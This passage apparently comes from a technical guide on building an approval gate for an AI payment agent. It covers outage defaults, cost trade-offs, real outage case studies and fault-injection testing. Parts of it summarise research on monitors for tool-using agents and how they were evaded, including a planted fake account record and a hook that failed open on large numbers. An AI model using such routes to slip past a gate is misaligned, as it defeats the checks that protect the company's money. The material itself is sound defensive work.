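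In the main experiment, a trading agent had a ceiling of $30,000 per order and a current limit of $10,000. Shajari changed the market from a tested condition to an unfamiliar one without changing the agent. The limit fell to $1,000, and instead of trading live, the agent could only propose simulated orders, which needed a person's approval. The agent regained its authority when the market returned to normal. Under a more risk-tolerant policy, the same change left the agent trading live with a limit of $5,000. The evidence doesn't determine how far to cut the agent's authority, so somebody has to choose the steps in advance.

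These scripted tests with a simulated broker show that the system follows its rules, but not that the lower limits would reduce losses in a real market. The tests also gave the system the market condition directly. Shajari acknowledges that an unobserved change leaves the old authority in place, and didn't test the system against someone who suppresses or delays evidence. If the market monitor stops reporting in a crash, its last "normal" report has to expire, or the agent will keep trading at the full limit.

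Two of the system's possible decisions are useful for payments. Hold keeps an action waiting for a missing condition, and Escalate sends it to a person. Both prevent the action from running in the meantime. Shajari also suggests restoring authority more slowly than the system removes it, so that an unreliable feed doesn't make the agent keep switching between limits.

### Defaults for the payment gate

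The builder can start from the age limits set earlier, which accepted an expected loss of 0.25 euros per payment from each fact. During an outage the alternative is a blocked payment, which also costs money, so the company might accept 1 euro. Each limit then becomes four times as long. (Whether 1 euro is reasonable depends on the cost of a block.)

| Fact | While the feed is down | After that |
|---|---|---|
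| The approval still stands | Use the last known value until it is 10 working hours old | Ask the manager by phone |
| The account is Acme's verified one | Use the last verified number until it is 2.5 hours old | Hold the payment until a clerk phones Acme on a number already on file |
| Enough budget remains | Use the last balance, less the gate's own payments, until it is 20 minutes old | Spend only from 10,000 euros that finance has set aside |
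| Acme is not under sanctions | Keep the normal limit of 1 hour | Block until a person checks the government's list directly |

The sanctions limit stays at 1 hour, although the formula would allow 4, because the average loss of 1 euro per payment is misleading. The actual loss would be a very rare penalty of 500,000 euros and a payment nobody can recall. A supplier that expects to be added to the sanctions list would also gain from an outage.

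The money set aside for the budget must be off limits to every other system, so that the gate can count it without the ledger. Two of Acme's usual invoices fit within the budget. If a fact has no last known value, as with an approval the gate has never read, the gate blocks the payment or asks a person.

These limits assume that only one fact is missing. If one outage takes down both the approvals and the supplier table, a payment that relies on two readings at their limits has an expected loss of 2 euros, and whatever caused the outage may have corrupted both. The gate should hold any payment that needs more than one extended value.

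The gate should not extend the agent's own permission to make payments, because managers often withdraw that permission when the agent is already misbehaving. But the gate can allow cancelling a payment that hasn't gone out yet, even when every other fact is missing, because a wrong cancellation usually only makes the payment late.

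## Working out what fail-closed defaults cost

Every safe payment the gate blocks costs the company something, even if only a clerk's time. Before deciding to fail closed, the builder should estimate how often the gate will block because a fact is missing and how much each block will cost.

### Hours blocked per year

Suppose each of the payment gate's four facts has one feed, each feed works 99.9% of the time, and the feeds fail independently. If the gate blocks whenever any feed is down, it blocks for this share of the year:

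$$1 - 0.999^4 \approx 0.4\%$$

Outages take up about 35 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If the gate handles 40 payments each working day, or about 10,000 a year, it will block about 40 of them because of outages, and nearly all of those 40 will be safe.

With three sources per fact and a quorum of two, the gate loses a fact only when two of its sources are down at once. For each fact, the chance of that is about 3 × 0.001², or 0.0003%.

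| Sources for each fact | Time blocked per year |
|---|---|
| One | 35 hours |
| Three, with a quorum of two and independent failures | 6 minutes |
| The same, but 10% of failures have a common cause | 3.6 hours |

In the last row, a tenth of each source's downtime, or 0.01% of the year, comes from an event that takes down all three sources for a fact. Across four facts, that is 3.5 hours. Independent failures add only about 5 minutes, so a fourth or fifth source would help very little, just as with false allows.

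Overlap between outages in the feeds for *different* facts has the opposite effect and reduces the time the gate blocks. If four facts each had a single feed, and all four feeds ran on one cloud provider and always failed together, the gate would block for about 9 hours a year instead of 35. Separating the sources for one fact therefore matters much more than separating the feeds for different facts.

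The sum is also right only if the gate blocks as soon as a feed goes down. A feed that is down 0.1% of the time might have one outage of almost nine hours a year or a hundred lasting five minutes each. If readings arrive often and the gate accepts them for up to an hour, it could keep working through all the short outages but would still block for most of the long one.

### Fees, delay and upkeep

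Three sources for each of four facts means eight more feeds. Suppose a blocked payment costs 200 euros in late fees, lost discounts and staff time. With 10% common-cause failures, the extra sources reduce blocked payments from 40 a year to 4, which saves about 7,200 euros. They pay for themselves if each feed costs less than about 900 euros a year. (They may be worth more than that, because a quorum also prevents blocks that come from a source's mistakes.)

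Waiting for two sources instead of one often adds little delay. If the gate queries three similar sources at the same time and waits for two answers, its median delay is the same as with one source, and very long waits are rarer. Suppose each source independently replies within 100 milliseconds 90% of the time. A gate that queries one source will wait longer than that for 10% of requests. Waiting for any two of three sources lowers this to 2.8%, but waiting for all three raises it to 27%.

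Upkeep can be the largest burden. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, keeps settings and user identities for many of its products in a data store, Workers KV. Robinson and Trautmann's *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* describes how the store originally kept every value with two outside providers. The providers had different limits, interfaces and ways of failing, and their copies kept falling out of sync. Early in 2025, Cloudflare dropped one provider to simplify the system, knowing that this increased the risk. On 12 June, the remaining provider had a global outage.

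Cloudflare couldn't switch the old provider back on because it had dismantled the infrastructure and the code no longer worked properly, so it built a second store of its own. To keep the two stores consistent, the system now retries failed writes, compares the two copies when it reads a value, and continually scans for differences. During testing, engineers found that a program could write a value and then read back the old one, and they briefly withdrew the new system to fix this. In a payment gate, the same fault could make a revoked approval look valid.

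Workers KV returns whichever answer arrives first and compares the two afterwards. This quorum of one protects against outages but not against a wrong answer. By the time the comparison revealed a mismatch, the gate would already have released the payment. Robinson and Trautmann also mention that the old system saved money by sending most reads to the faster provider, which let differences between the copies go unnoticed indefinitely.

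### The break-even rule

Let q be the probability that an action is unsafe, given that the fact is missing. Let H be the harm of a false allow and C the cost of a false block. Allowing the action costs qH on average, and blocking it costs (1 − q)C. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

$$q > \frac{C}{H + C}$$

With C at 200 euros, the thresholds are:

| Harm of a false allow | Block when q is above |
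|---|---|
| 500 euros, such as an unwanted payment that the supplier mostly refunds | 29% |
| 50,000 euros, such as a series of payments into a fraudster's account | 0.4% |
| 500,000 euros, such as a penalty for breaching sanctions | 0.04% |

The cost of a block, C, depends on how long it lasts. The outage defaults chosen earlier allow an expected loss of 1 euro per payment, which is right under this rule if a block costs about 1 euro. That is plausible for an invoice that isn't due for two weeks, but on the due date C may be 200 euros. If an unwanted payment costs 400 euros after refunds, the gate should then block only when the chance that approval is missing exceeds 33%. Managers withdraw only 2% of approvals over the whole waiting period, so the gate should rely on the last known approval and pay.

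Asking a person can be cheaper than allowing or blocking. Suppose a phone call costs 15 euros and always establishes the fact. With H at 50,000 euros, the call is the cheapest choice whenever q is between 0.03% and about 92%. This assumes somebody is free to make the call, which may not be true when an outage affects every payment at once.

The rule gives an absurd answer for sanctions. If Acme's chance of being listed is 1 in 1,000 per year, as assumed, q would take about 800 working hours to reach the threshold of 0.04%. The rule would therefore allow the gate to approve payments to Acme for about five months without checking a sanctions list. A company can't set a lawful rate of sanctions breaches by weighing costs, and the calculation also assumes that the outage is unrelated to whether Acme is listed.

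### When an attacker can cause the outage

The everyday rate of unsafe payments is the right value for q only if unsafe payments are no more likely than safe ones to have a missing fact. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent and the feed is down 0.1% of the time. Accidental outages affect about 10 honest payments in every 10,000. If they affect fraudulent payments equally, a payment with a missing fact still has a 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) chance of being fraudulent, well below the 0.4% threshold, so the gate should allow it.

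If the fraudster can always hide the fact for the fraudulent payment, one of the 11 payments with a missing fact is fraudulent, so q is about 9% and the gate should block them. If the fraudster has to take down the whole feed for an hour to do this, the fact will also be missing for about 5 more honest payments, which lowers q to about 6%. Even if only one fraudster in 20 could hide the fact, q would be about 0.5%, still above the threshold.

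A more reliable feed makes a missing fact more suspicious. If the feed is accidentally down only 0.01% of the time, then among 10,000 payments, about one honest payment has a missing fact, and so does the one fraudulent payment. Half of the payments with a missing fact are then fraudulent, so q is 50%.

Failing closed removes the incentive the KelpDAO attackers had to cause an outage, but it lets someone who only wants to disrupt the company stop all its payments by causing one.

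### Google Cloud's blank fields

On 12 June 2025, Google's Service Control program blocked requests to the company's cloud services around the world. The program checks that each request is authorised and within the customer's usage quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report.

On 29 May, Google added code for extra quota checks and released it region by region. Nothing failed at first, because no policy used the code yet. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database, which copied it worldwide within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

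Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. In one large region, recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting programs all queried the same database and overloaded it. A payment gate could cause the same problem if it queried the purchasing system about every held payment as soon as that system recovered, so the gate should spread these requests over random intervals.

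The requests failed because Service Control, the program that checked them, had crashed, not because anyone had chosen to fail closed. Google promised to isolate Service Control's functions and make it fail open, so that it could still serve requests if one check failed. This makes sense for quotas, since the usual harm is that a customer uses too much of a service for a while. But failing open on authorisation could let strangers read a customer's files. Google didn't specify in its published plan how it will treat each kind of check. Separating the checks is still useful, because a blank field in a quota rule then can't block properly authorised requests.

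ThousandEyes, which monitors internet services from outside, infers in its *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) that some copies of Service Control took the blank fields in a policy to mean that the user had no permissions. Its evidence is that requests from the music service Spotify received a steady stream of "unauthorised" errors, while other services mostly saw timeouts and server errors, but Google's report mentions only crashes.

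Google also plans to roll out policy data gradually, so that it can catch errors before they reach every region. A gradual rollout delays correct data too, so in a payment gate it would suit a change to a spending rule but not a withdrawn approval.

Redundancy within Google's cloud didn't help its customers. The software company GitLab runs its service in three zones so that it can move traffic away from one that fails. GitLab's *Google cloud outage causing multiple issues* (2025) records that all three were equally affected for 2 hours and 56 minutes, a third of the yearly downtime of a feed with 99.9% availability. GitLab kept its monitoring data in the same cloud, so it also lost some of its measurements of the outage's severity.

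### Cloudflare on the same day

Google's outage also brought down most of Workers KV, and about 90% of requests to the store failed. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, report how each of the company's products responded over the next two and a half hours. Several of these products are gates that depended on facts in the store:

| Product | Missing fact | Response | Result |
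|---|---|---|---|
| Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications | The user's identity and the company's rules | Fail closed | Every identity-based login failed |
| Gateway, which filters employees' internet traffic | The user's identity and the state of the device | Fail closed | Users of its proxy couldn't connect |
| Turnstile, which tells people from bots | Whether a visitor's token had already been used | Engineers switched off the check | Visitors got through, but a token could work more than once |

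Access also accepts logins that don't depend on a person's identity, such as a token that one program presents to another. These logins kept working because the gate still had every fact it needed to check them, so it wasn't failing open. A company that relied on Access could therefore have kept its automated jobs running while none of its employees could log in.

Failing closed is easy to defend for Access, since letting in an unidentified person could expose a company's internal systems. But anyone who needed to log in lost more than two hours of work. With Turnstile, the harm from failing open was smaller. An attacker could reuse a valid token, but a bot still had to pass the test to get one. Hartman and Desai describe this reuse as a possible attack and don't report that anyone tried it.

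Companies can use Cloudflare's emergency override to disconnect employees' devices from its network, which would have been useful while Gateway was blocking traffic. But the override failed too, because it also depended on Workers KV. A payment gate could have the same weakness if its emergency procedure requires a manager to approve payments in the purchasing system that has gone down.

A less harmful failure occurred during another Cloudflare outage, on 18 November 2025, when the company's email filter lost access to a source that rates the reputation of senders' addresses. According to Cloudflare (2025), the filter kept delivering mail but detected spam less accurately, with no critical effect on customers. Failing open was the right default because letting through a few extra spam messages does much less harm than blocking all of a company's email.

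### Waymo's stopped cars

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request to a person at a remote centre to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a surge of requests created a backlog, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

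Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's transport regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The first signals went dark at about noon but caused the cars little trouble. At around 5 pm the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and the company suspended its service at 5:55 pm. It recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. One car could stop several times, so the total is not a count of cars, although San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), describes it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

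Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that such cars are generally programmed to stop when unsure. One car stopping at a junction causes a short delay. When many cars stop at once, much of the harm falls on other people. According to SFCTA, stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. So C for a single block can depend on how many other blocks occur at the same time.

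A queue grows quickly when requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose ten people can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. If 15 requests arrive each minute, the wait is usually short. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by 5 a minute, so after an hour 300 cars or payments are waiting and a new request waits 15 minutes. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation for the real outage. The hotline for emergency services was also overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that one call took 53 minutes to reach a representative.

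Waymo's main remedy was to give the cars the missing context. A Waymo manager told a city hearing that the company can now mark a region as being in a blackout, so cars there don't need to ask about each dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The blackout marker can itself be wrong or late, and a mistake would affect every car in the region. But it is far easier to have one person check the marker carefully than to arrange hundreds of separate confirmations.

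The equivalent for the payment gate is to group held payments by the missing fact. If the purchasing system is down and 20 payments depend on one manager's approvals, a clerk can call the manager once and read out the whole list.

### When people stop believing the gate

False blocks also reduce people's trust, and staff who expect a block to be a mistake will start to override it without checking. Airline pilots have had this problem with terrain warnings. The warning system compares the plane's satellite position with a map of the ground and calls out "PULL UP" if the plane seems about to hit something. Near armed conflicts, transmitters broadcast fake satellite signals that give the plane a wrong position, which can set off the alarm at cruising altitude, far above any mountain.

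OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), which drew on 950 people from across aviation, found that false warnings had become routine. Crews had begun to distrust warnings and react late, and the group feared that they would take genuine ones less seriously. A pilot who obeyed a false alarm could climb into the path of another plane. One air traffic control centre received 595 reports of spoofing in seven months, along with 36 reports of terrain warnings and 8 of uncoordinated climbs that it attributed to spoofing.

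The FAA, the US aviation regulator, says in its slides that pilots can either ignore the alerts or carry out the mandatory manoeuvres, and that they cannot mute the sound. OPSGROUP recommends that crews switch off the system's look-ahead function in affected areas, if their procedures allow it. That stops the false alarms but also removes the protection. The spoofed position can make the system miss real danger anyway, as the pilots' federation IFALPA (2025) points out, so the same false fact can cause both false alarms and missed dangers.

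In July 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warned in *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) of false "PULL UP" alerts in every phase of flight from cruise to landing. Some of these alerts had led to steep, uncoordinated climbs. The president of IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told ABC 17 News that false warnings were "becoming normalized".

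This evidence comes mostly from crews' own reports and expert judgement. It shows that pilots trust the warnings less, but not how many genuine warnings they have ignored. A pilot can disregard a terrain warning, whereas a gate stops the action. But if staff can release a blocked payment, the gate's protection also depends on their judgement.

C can also include the losses that result when staff stop trusting the gate. Suppose a gate stops two fraudulent payments a year, each of which would have cost 50,000 euros, and wrongly blocks 200 safe ones at 200 euros each. It prevents 100,000 euros of losses and costs 40,000. If the false blocks make staff so careless that they release one of the fraudulent payments, the company loses another 50,000 euros, or 250 for each false block. This raises C to 450 euros and cuts the gate's yearly benefit from 60,000 euros to 10,000. With a guard like the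 strictest ones in ShiftGuard, which blocked many harmless changes, staff might become that careless within days.

### When blocking helps the agent succeed

A block can also save work. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this in *Reason Less, Verify More* with an airline customer-service agent on 50 simulated tasks. The airline's policy forbids some changes, such as cancelling certain tickets, but the agent's tools carry them out anyway. If the agent makes a forbidden change, the database ends up in the wrong state without any error message. This happened in 78% of the failures they observed.

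Reddy and colleagues added four small gates that read the booking database before each change. One blocks a cancellation unless the ticket's fare, timing, insurance and flight status allow it. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with different random seeds gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they didn't repeat that test. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026, which probably attempt fewer forbidden changes.

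The gain came mainly from tasks where a gate blocked something. On those 26 tasks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose by 5 points, which could be chance. When a gate blocked an agent, it gave the reason, and the agent could try something else. Without the gate, a forbidden cancellation would have gone through and made the task fail. In one task, the customer lied to get a cancellation. The agent handled this correctly in at most one attempt in 16 without a gate and in all 16 with the gates, because the gate took the facts from the database instead of the customer.

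These results don't support failing closed when a fact is missing, because the gates could always read the database, and the system allowed the change if a gate's own code failed. The experiment shows that a block can help when the gate has correct facts and the agent has another way to finish the task. If there is no other way, the agent can get stuck. In another task, it kept running into the same block and failed all five attempts.

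The gates also varied greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared blocked changes with the correct solution to each task, for five candidate gates including one they left out of the final set:

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Change in success rate when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 5% | +3 points |
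| Basic economy fares | 18 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

They conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all the gain. It was the most accurate of the busy gates, but removing it reduced the gain by only 2 points out of about 12. Perhaps the other gates caught some of the same mistakes, or the differences in the last column are mostly due to chance.

In a retail version of the test, the tools already refused forbidden changes. The success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be chance, although a bug in the gates did block some valid retries. A gate that repeats a check the target system already makes adds little benefit and creates a new source of false blocks.

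The break-even rule also applies to a gate's record of correct blocks. The baggage gate was right in 2 of 42 cases, so it made 20 false blocks for each correct one. It is worth keeping only if a false allow costs more than 20 times as much as a false block, which is unlikely for a mispriced suitcase. Under the payment gate's sanctions rule, a false allow costs 500,000 euros and a false block costs 200, a ratio of 2,500 to 1. With the same 5% record, that rule would be well worth keeping, as long as the clerks continued to check every block.

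## Testing a gate with bad facts

Age limits, quorums and outage defaults are predictions about what the gate will do when a fact goes bad. The builder can check them by making facts go bad on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many real faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for on a live system.

### Faults and expected results

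For the payment gate, the tester puts a small program between the gate and each feed. The program can delay, discard or change readings, or repeat old ones, without altering the gate's code. A test bank receives the payments, so no money moves.

Each fault needs at least two test payments, because a gate that blocked everything would get a perfect score if the test contained only payments it should stop. The table therefore pairs each harmful case with a matching harmless one, using the limits and defaults set earlier.

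| Fault | Harmful case: the gate should not pay | Harmless twin: the gate should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Delay: hold back the sanctions readings | The newest reading is 70 minutes old | The newest reading is 50 minutes old and clear |
| Freeze: keep resending the 9:00 budget balance | At 9:25 the agent proposes 12,000 euros, more than the 10,000 set aside for outages | At 9:25 the agent proposes 4,200 euros |
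| Drop: discard one message from the purchasing system | The lost message withdrew Acme's approval | The lost message withdrew another supplier's approval |
| Corrupt: cut the new sanctions file from 15,000 entries to 200 | The supplier is on the previous list but not in the short file | The supplier is on neither, and the previous list is 20 minutes old |
| Forge: send a new account number signed by an unknown signer | The payment goes to the new account | The payment goes to the verified account |
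| Disagree: silence one of the three account sources | Only one of the other two confirms the account | Both of the others confirm it |
| Cut off: stop the purchasing system and the supplier table | The approval reading is 3 hours old and the account reading 1 hour | The approval reading is 3 hours old and the account reading 20 minutes |
| Restore: bring every feed back at once after two hours | A manager withdrew the approval during the outage | The approval still stands, and the gate pays exactly once |

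In several of the harmful cases, the gate should also send a request to a person, so the tester checks that somebody receives it. During each fault, the agent should still be able to cancel a payment that hasn't gone out.

The tester has to write the expected results in advance, from the company's rules, not from the gate's output. Comparing two versions of the gate isn't enough, as Shaw (2026) found in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*. Shaw's gate, Oathpost, evaluates each rule with two separate programs and returns no decision if their answers differ. Shaw made 350 small changes to the code to imitate bugs. Of the 343 that loaded, 66% made the programs give different answers on at least one case, while 25% passed every test (some of these changes were harmless). Five bugs were in code that both programs share. They changed both answers in the same way, and only a written expected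 result exposed them.

### What happened when the faults were real

In *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), Shaw broke the components that Oathpost depends on, including its database, cache and policy engine. Shaw sent the gate 30 requests a second, injected a fault after 20 seconds, repaired it after 40, and repeated each of 13 faults five times. When the database crashed, the gate refused nearly every request, then recovered within five seconds of the repair. Delaying database traffic by 50 milliseconds in each direction did almost as much damage, and only about 12% of the requests sent during that fault got a decision.

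The database enforced the time limits on queries, so freezing it left nothing to end the requests that were waiting for it. They piled up until the gate reached its maximum of 64 and refused the rest. A payment gate should therefore enforce its own time limit for every source.

Across all the runs, 4,548 decisions (3.6%) also came too late to use. They reached the client more than 2 seconds after the request, when Oathpost's client library would already have given up. Some of these requests had waited for the database to come back. Shaw suggests sending the client's deadline with each request, so that the gate refuses once the deadline has passed, but didn't test this.

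The agent can't be relied on to catch bad facts that get past the gate. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into the tools of six models on 24 tasks. Agents treated explicit error messages as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but plausible wrong values in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a fault, so some of the 58.8% was probably chance. Telling agents to check each result made no clear difference. The models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind the best of late 2026. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent setups similarly passed about 92% of tests in which a tool failed, but only about 48% of those in which it returned bad data.

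Kraishan's experiment also shows why the tester should confirm that each fault took effect. One fault removed a tool, but in 29% of its trials the agent didn't call that tool, so the fault never occurred. Counting those trials would have made the agents look more robust than they were.

### Scoring in pairs

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, give a pair credit only if the system handles both halves correctly. Let D be 1 if the forbidden action goes through and 0 if it doesn't, and let A be 1 if the permitted action goes through and 0 if it doesn't:

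$$\text{pair score} = (1 - D) \times A$$

A gate that blocks everything or allows everything scores 0. A gate that blocks half of all payments at random averages 25%. Each harmful payment and its harmless twin should differ only in the fact under test, like the harmful and harmless changes that Zheng and colleagues paired in ShiftGuard. If all the harmful payments were large and all the harmless ones small, a gate could score well by blocking large payments.

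In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used pairs of values of the same type and allowed the agents to share only one value from each pair. A reviewer that judged by type usually withheld the forbidden value, but it never got a whole pair right because it failed to pass on the permitted one. When the system identified each value and enforced the decision in code, it got about 99% of pairs right.

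Another experiment tested what happens when permissions change. In each of 240 evaluations, the policy had switched from allowing an action to forbidding it, or the reverse.

| Policy the system used | Forbidden actions committed | Permitted actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| A cached copy | 120 of 240 evaluations | 0 of 120 |
| The current policy, read again | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| The current policy, plus a version check | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

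The cached copy was wrong by design in every evaluation, so the gate permitted all 120 actions that were now forbidden and none of the 120 that were now allowed. The 50% rate measures the damage once a copy is out of date and doesn't show how often that happens.

The version check required each proposal to match the current policy version and the recorded origin of the action. It stopped the one remaining forbidden action but also blocked 37 permitted ones. Under the break-even rule, that is worthwhile only if a false allow does more than 37 times as much harm as a false block. A sanctions breach easily meets that test, but an unwanted payment that Acme mostly refunds doesn't. However, one event is weak evidence, and the true rate of false allows without the check could plausibly be as high as 4.6%, or five or six in 120 forbidden actions.

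Recovering from a block was harder than avoiding one. In a separate set of 240 evaluations, the agents' proposals relied on the old policy, and the version check blocked them all. The agents then got a message naming the mismatch and one chance to try again. None of the 120 permitted actions went through, and the agents failed the surrounding task every time, although they had completed it when they didn't attempt a repair. Agents that read the current policy *before* writing their proposals completed all 120 permitted actions. These models were also older, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may repair a proposal more reliably. For the payment gate, it is still safer to discard a blocked proposal and have the agent start again from current facts.

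### What existing benchmarks leave out

Recorded attacks could save a builder from writing a gate's test cases by hand. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using AgentDojo and STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a series of ordinary-looking tool calls ends in a harmful one. They ran the recordings through MonPoly, a program that checks a log against rules about the order and timing of events. Each of their five rules required an earlier approval for one kind of risky action, such as deleting data or sending money.

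The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs (36 of 123). In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. If one payment in 10,000 were fraudulent and the overall rates held, the rules would flag about 4,200 honest payments for every fraudulent one they caught. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking actions.

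Most of these false alarms come from the recordings. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so no action could satisfy a rule that required one. The rules only flagged risky types of action, which a list of keywords could have done. Better record-keeping wouldn't help, because AgentDojo's user sends a single message at the start and can't approve anything after that. Neither collection records times, so a builder can't use them to test an age limit. τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, does contain approvals but has no labelled attacks. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything.

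The researchers then tried a rule that flagged a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in earlier account data. In the banking tasks, it flagged 24% of harmless runs, down from 44% under the general rule for payments, and detected 70% of successful attacks, down from 79%. But an attacker could get 94% of the previously flagged attacks through by planting one line that looked like an account record. The researchers stopped all of these evasions by changing the rule to trust a recipient only if it came from the reply to a lookup the agent had made.

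Without the planted line, the weak and strong versions of the rule gave identical results. A test set therefore needs some cases where an attacker knows the rule and tries to supply the fact it checks for.

### What to record at each decision

A gate can reach the right decision from the wrong facts. In Shaw's comparison of entry points, 97 of 217 injected faults that removed a request's arguments left the decision unchanged. The tests caught them only by comparing the request the gate recorded with the one the agent had made. The log therefore needs the facts as well as the decision. A record for the payment gate might contain:

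| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Pay Acme 4,200 euros for invoice 1187, account ending 3021 |
| Decision | Allowed at 10:30 |
| Rule version | Version 31, including the age limits and quorum then in force |
| Approval | Stands; purchasing system, change 42; 40 minutes old |
| Account | Clerk and bank confirm; supplier register did not answer; oldest reading 25 minutes old |
| Budget | 35,000 euros left; finance ledger; 2 minutes old |
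| Sanctions | No match for Acme or its three owners; list version 812; 50 minutes old |
| Disagreement or default used | None |
| Outcome | Bank confirmed the payment at 10:31 |

If the gate can't evaluate a rule, the record should list that rule as "not evaluated" and never as "passed". Kekatos and colleagues also recommend recording the session, the state before and after the action, and whether each piece of data came from a trusted source.

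The gate should save the record before it releases the payment, and block the payment if it can't save the record. Oathpost does this, and Shaw found that its log contained all 125,112 decisions that clients had received. Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed each record before writing it to disk. With that setting, the log lost seven decisions that clients had received over five crashes, including at least one in each crash. Oathpost's log is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so that alterations can be detected. But the lost entries were the newest, so the shortened chain still passed every check.

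A log can also contain approvals for actions that never happened. In 287 cases, Oathpost recorded a decision but the client never got an answer. Comparing the payment gate's log with the bank statement every night would expose both kinds of mismatch. Saving the record first took about 45% of Oathpost's processing time at light load. On a laptop, Oathpost could still make about 58 decisions a second for one customer, while the payment gate needs about 40 a day.

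### What to watch over time

The records let the company track several measures:

- **Age at use:** how close each fact is to its limit when the gate relies on it. A steady rise can reveal a failing feed before the gate starts blocking.
- **Defaults:** the share of payments that relied on a last known value or on the money set aside for outages.
- **Disagreement:** how often the sources for a fact conflict. A fall to almost zero deserves as much attention as a rise.
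- **Blocks and overrides:** which fact caused each block, whether it was right, and how long staff took to release it. Releases within seconds suggest that nobody is checking.
- **False allows:** each night, the company can use the purchasing system's history to work out what was true when each payment left, then apply the rule again. This finds late and lost facts, but not records that were wrong at the source.

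A monitor has to query a source through the same path and with the same identity as the gate, because the source may return different data to different callers, as the altered nodes at KelpDAO did. The data can also differ by accident, for example if the monitor reads from a different cache or its account can read more records.

The result can also depend on the route into the gate. Oathpost can check an agent's actions at four points, and Shaw sent the same cases through all of them. One is a hook that coding agents run before each tool call. When a call contained a whole number of 2^53 (about 9 quadrillion) or more, the hook failed to consult the gate. If the session failed open, the hook didn't block the call or record a decision, and only a counter of missing evidence went up. The other three routes correctly denied the same calls, so a monitor that used one of them would have reported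 that everything was working. A 17-digit payment reference could trigger such a fault if the tool sends it as a number.

The company can send two test payments a day along the agent's usual route, one to a fictional supplier on its copy of the sanctions list and one of a cent to its own account. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that marks injected faults in the same log as normal activity, so that auditors don't mistake them for real faults. For test payments, the mark should be only in the log, because a compromised source that saw it in the request could recognise the test and return correct data.

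### How much a clean result proves

If Shaw's 125,112 decisions had been independent trials, finding none missing would put the chance of losing one below about 1 in 42,000, with 95% confidence. But the risk is concentrated in the moments when a component breaks, and most of the faults occurred only five times. Shaw therefore treats the fault as the unit to count. If each fault causes a failure with probability p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that n clean trials leave plausible:

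$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After five clean trials, p could still be as high as 45%. It takes 59 clean trials to bring that upper limit below 5%. The trials should break the feed at different moments, since repeating the same timing tests little that is new.

Shaw also injected only one fault at a time. Testing single faults wouldn't have revealed Aave's faulty limit, which came from two settings that each stayed within their own rules. The eight faults in the payment test can form 28 pairs, few enough to test them all.

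Testers also choose faults they already know about. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) based its faults on public GitHub reports, where some kinds of failure are more likely to appear than others. It therefore describes its test as "a stress test rather than a certification instrument". The payment table has the same limitation, and its equal numbers of harmful and harmless payments do not show how often each kind occurs.

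Injecting faults into the feeds also can't reveal that a clerk has verified the wrong account number, because the feeds will deliver that number without error. To test that step, the company can send the clerk a fake request to change a supplier's account and see which phone number the clerk calls.
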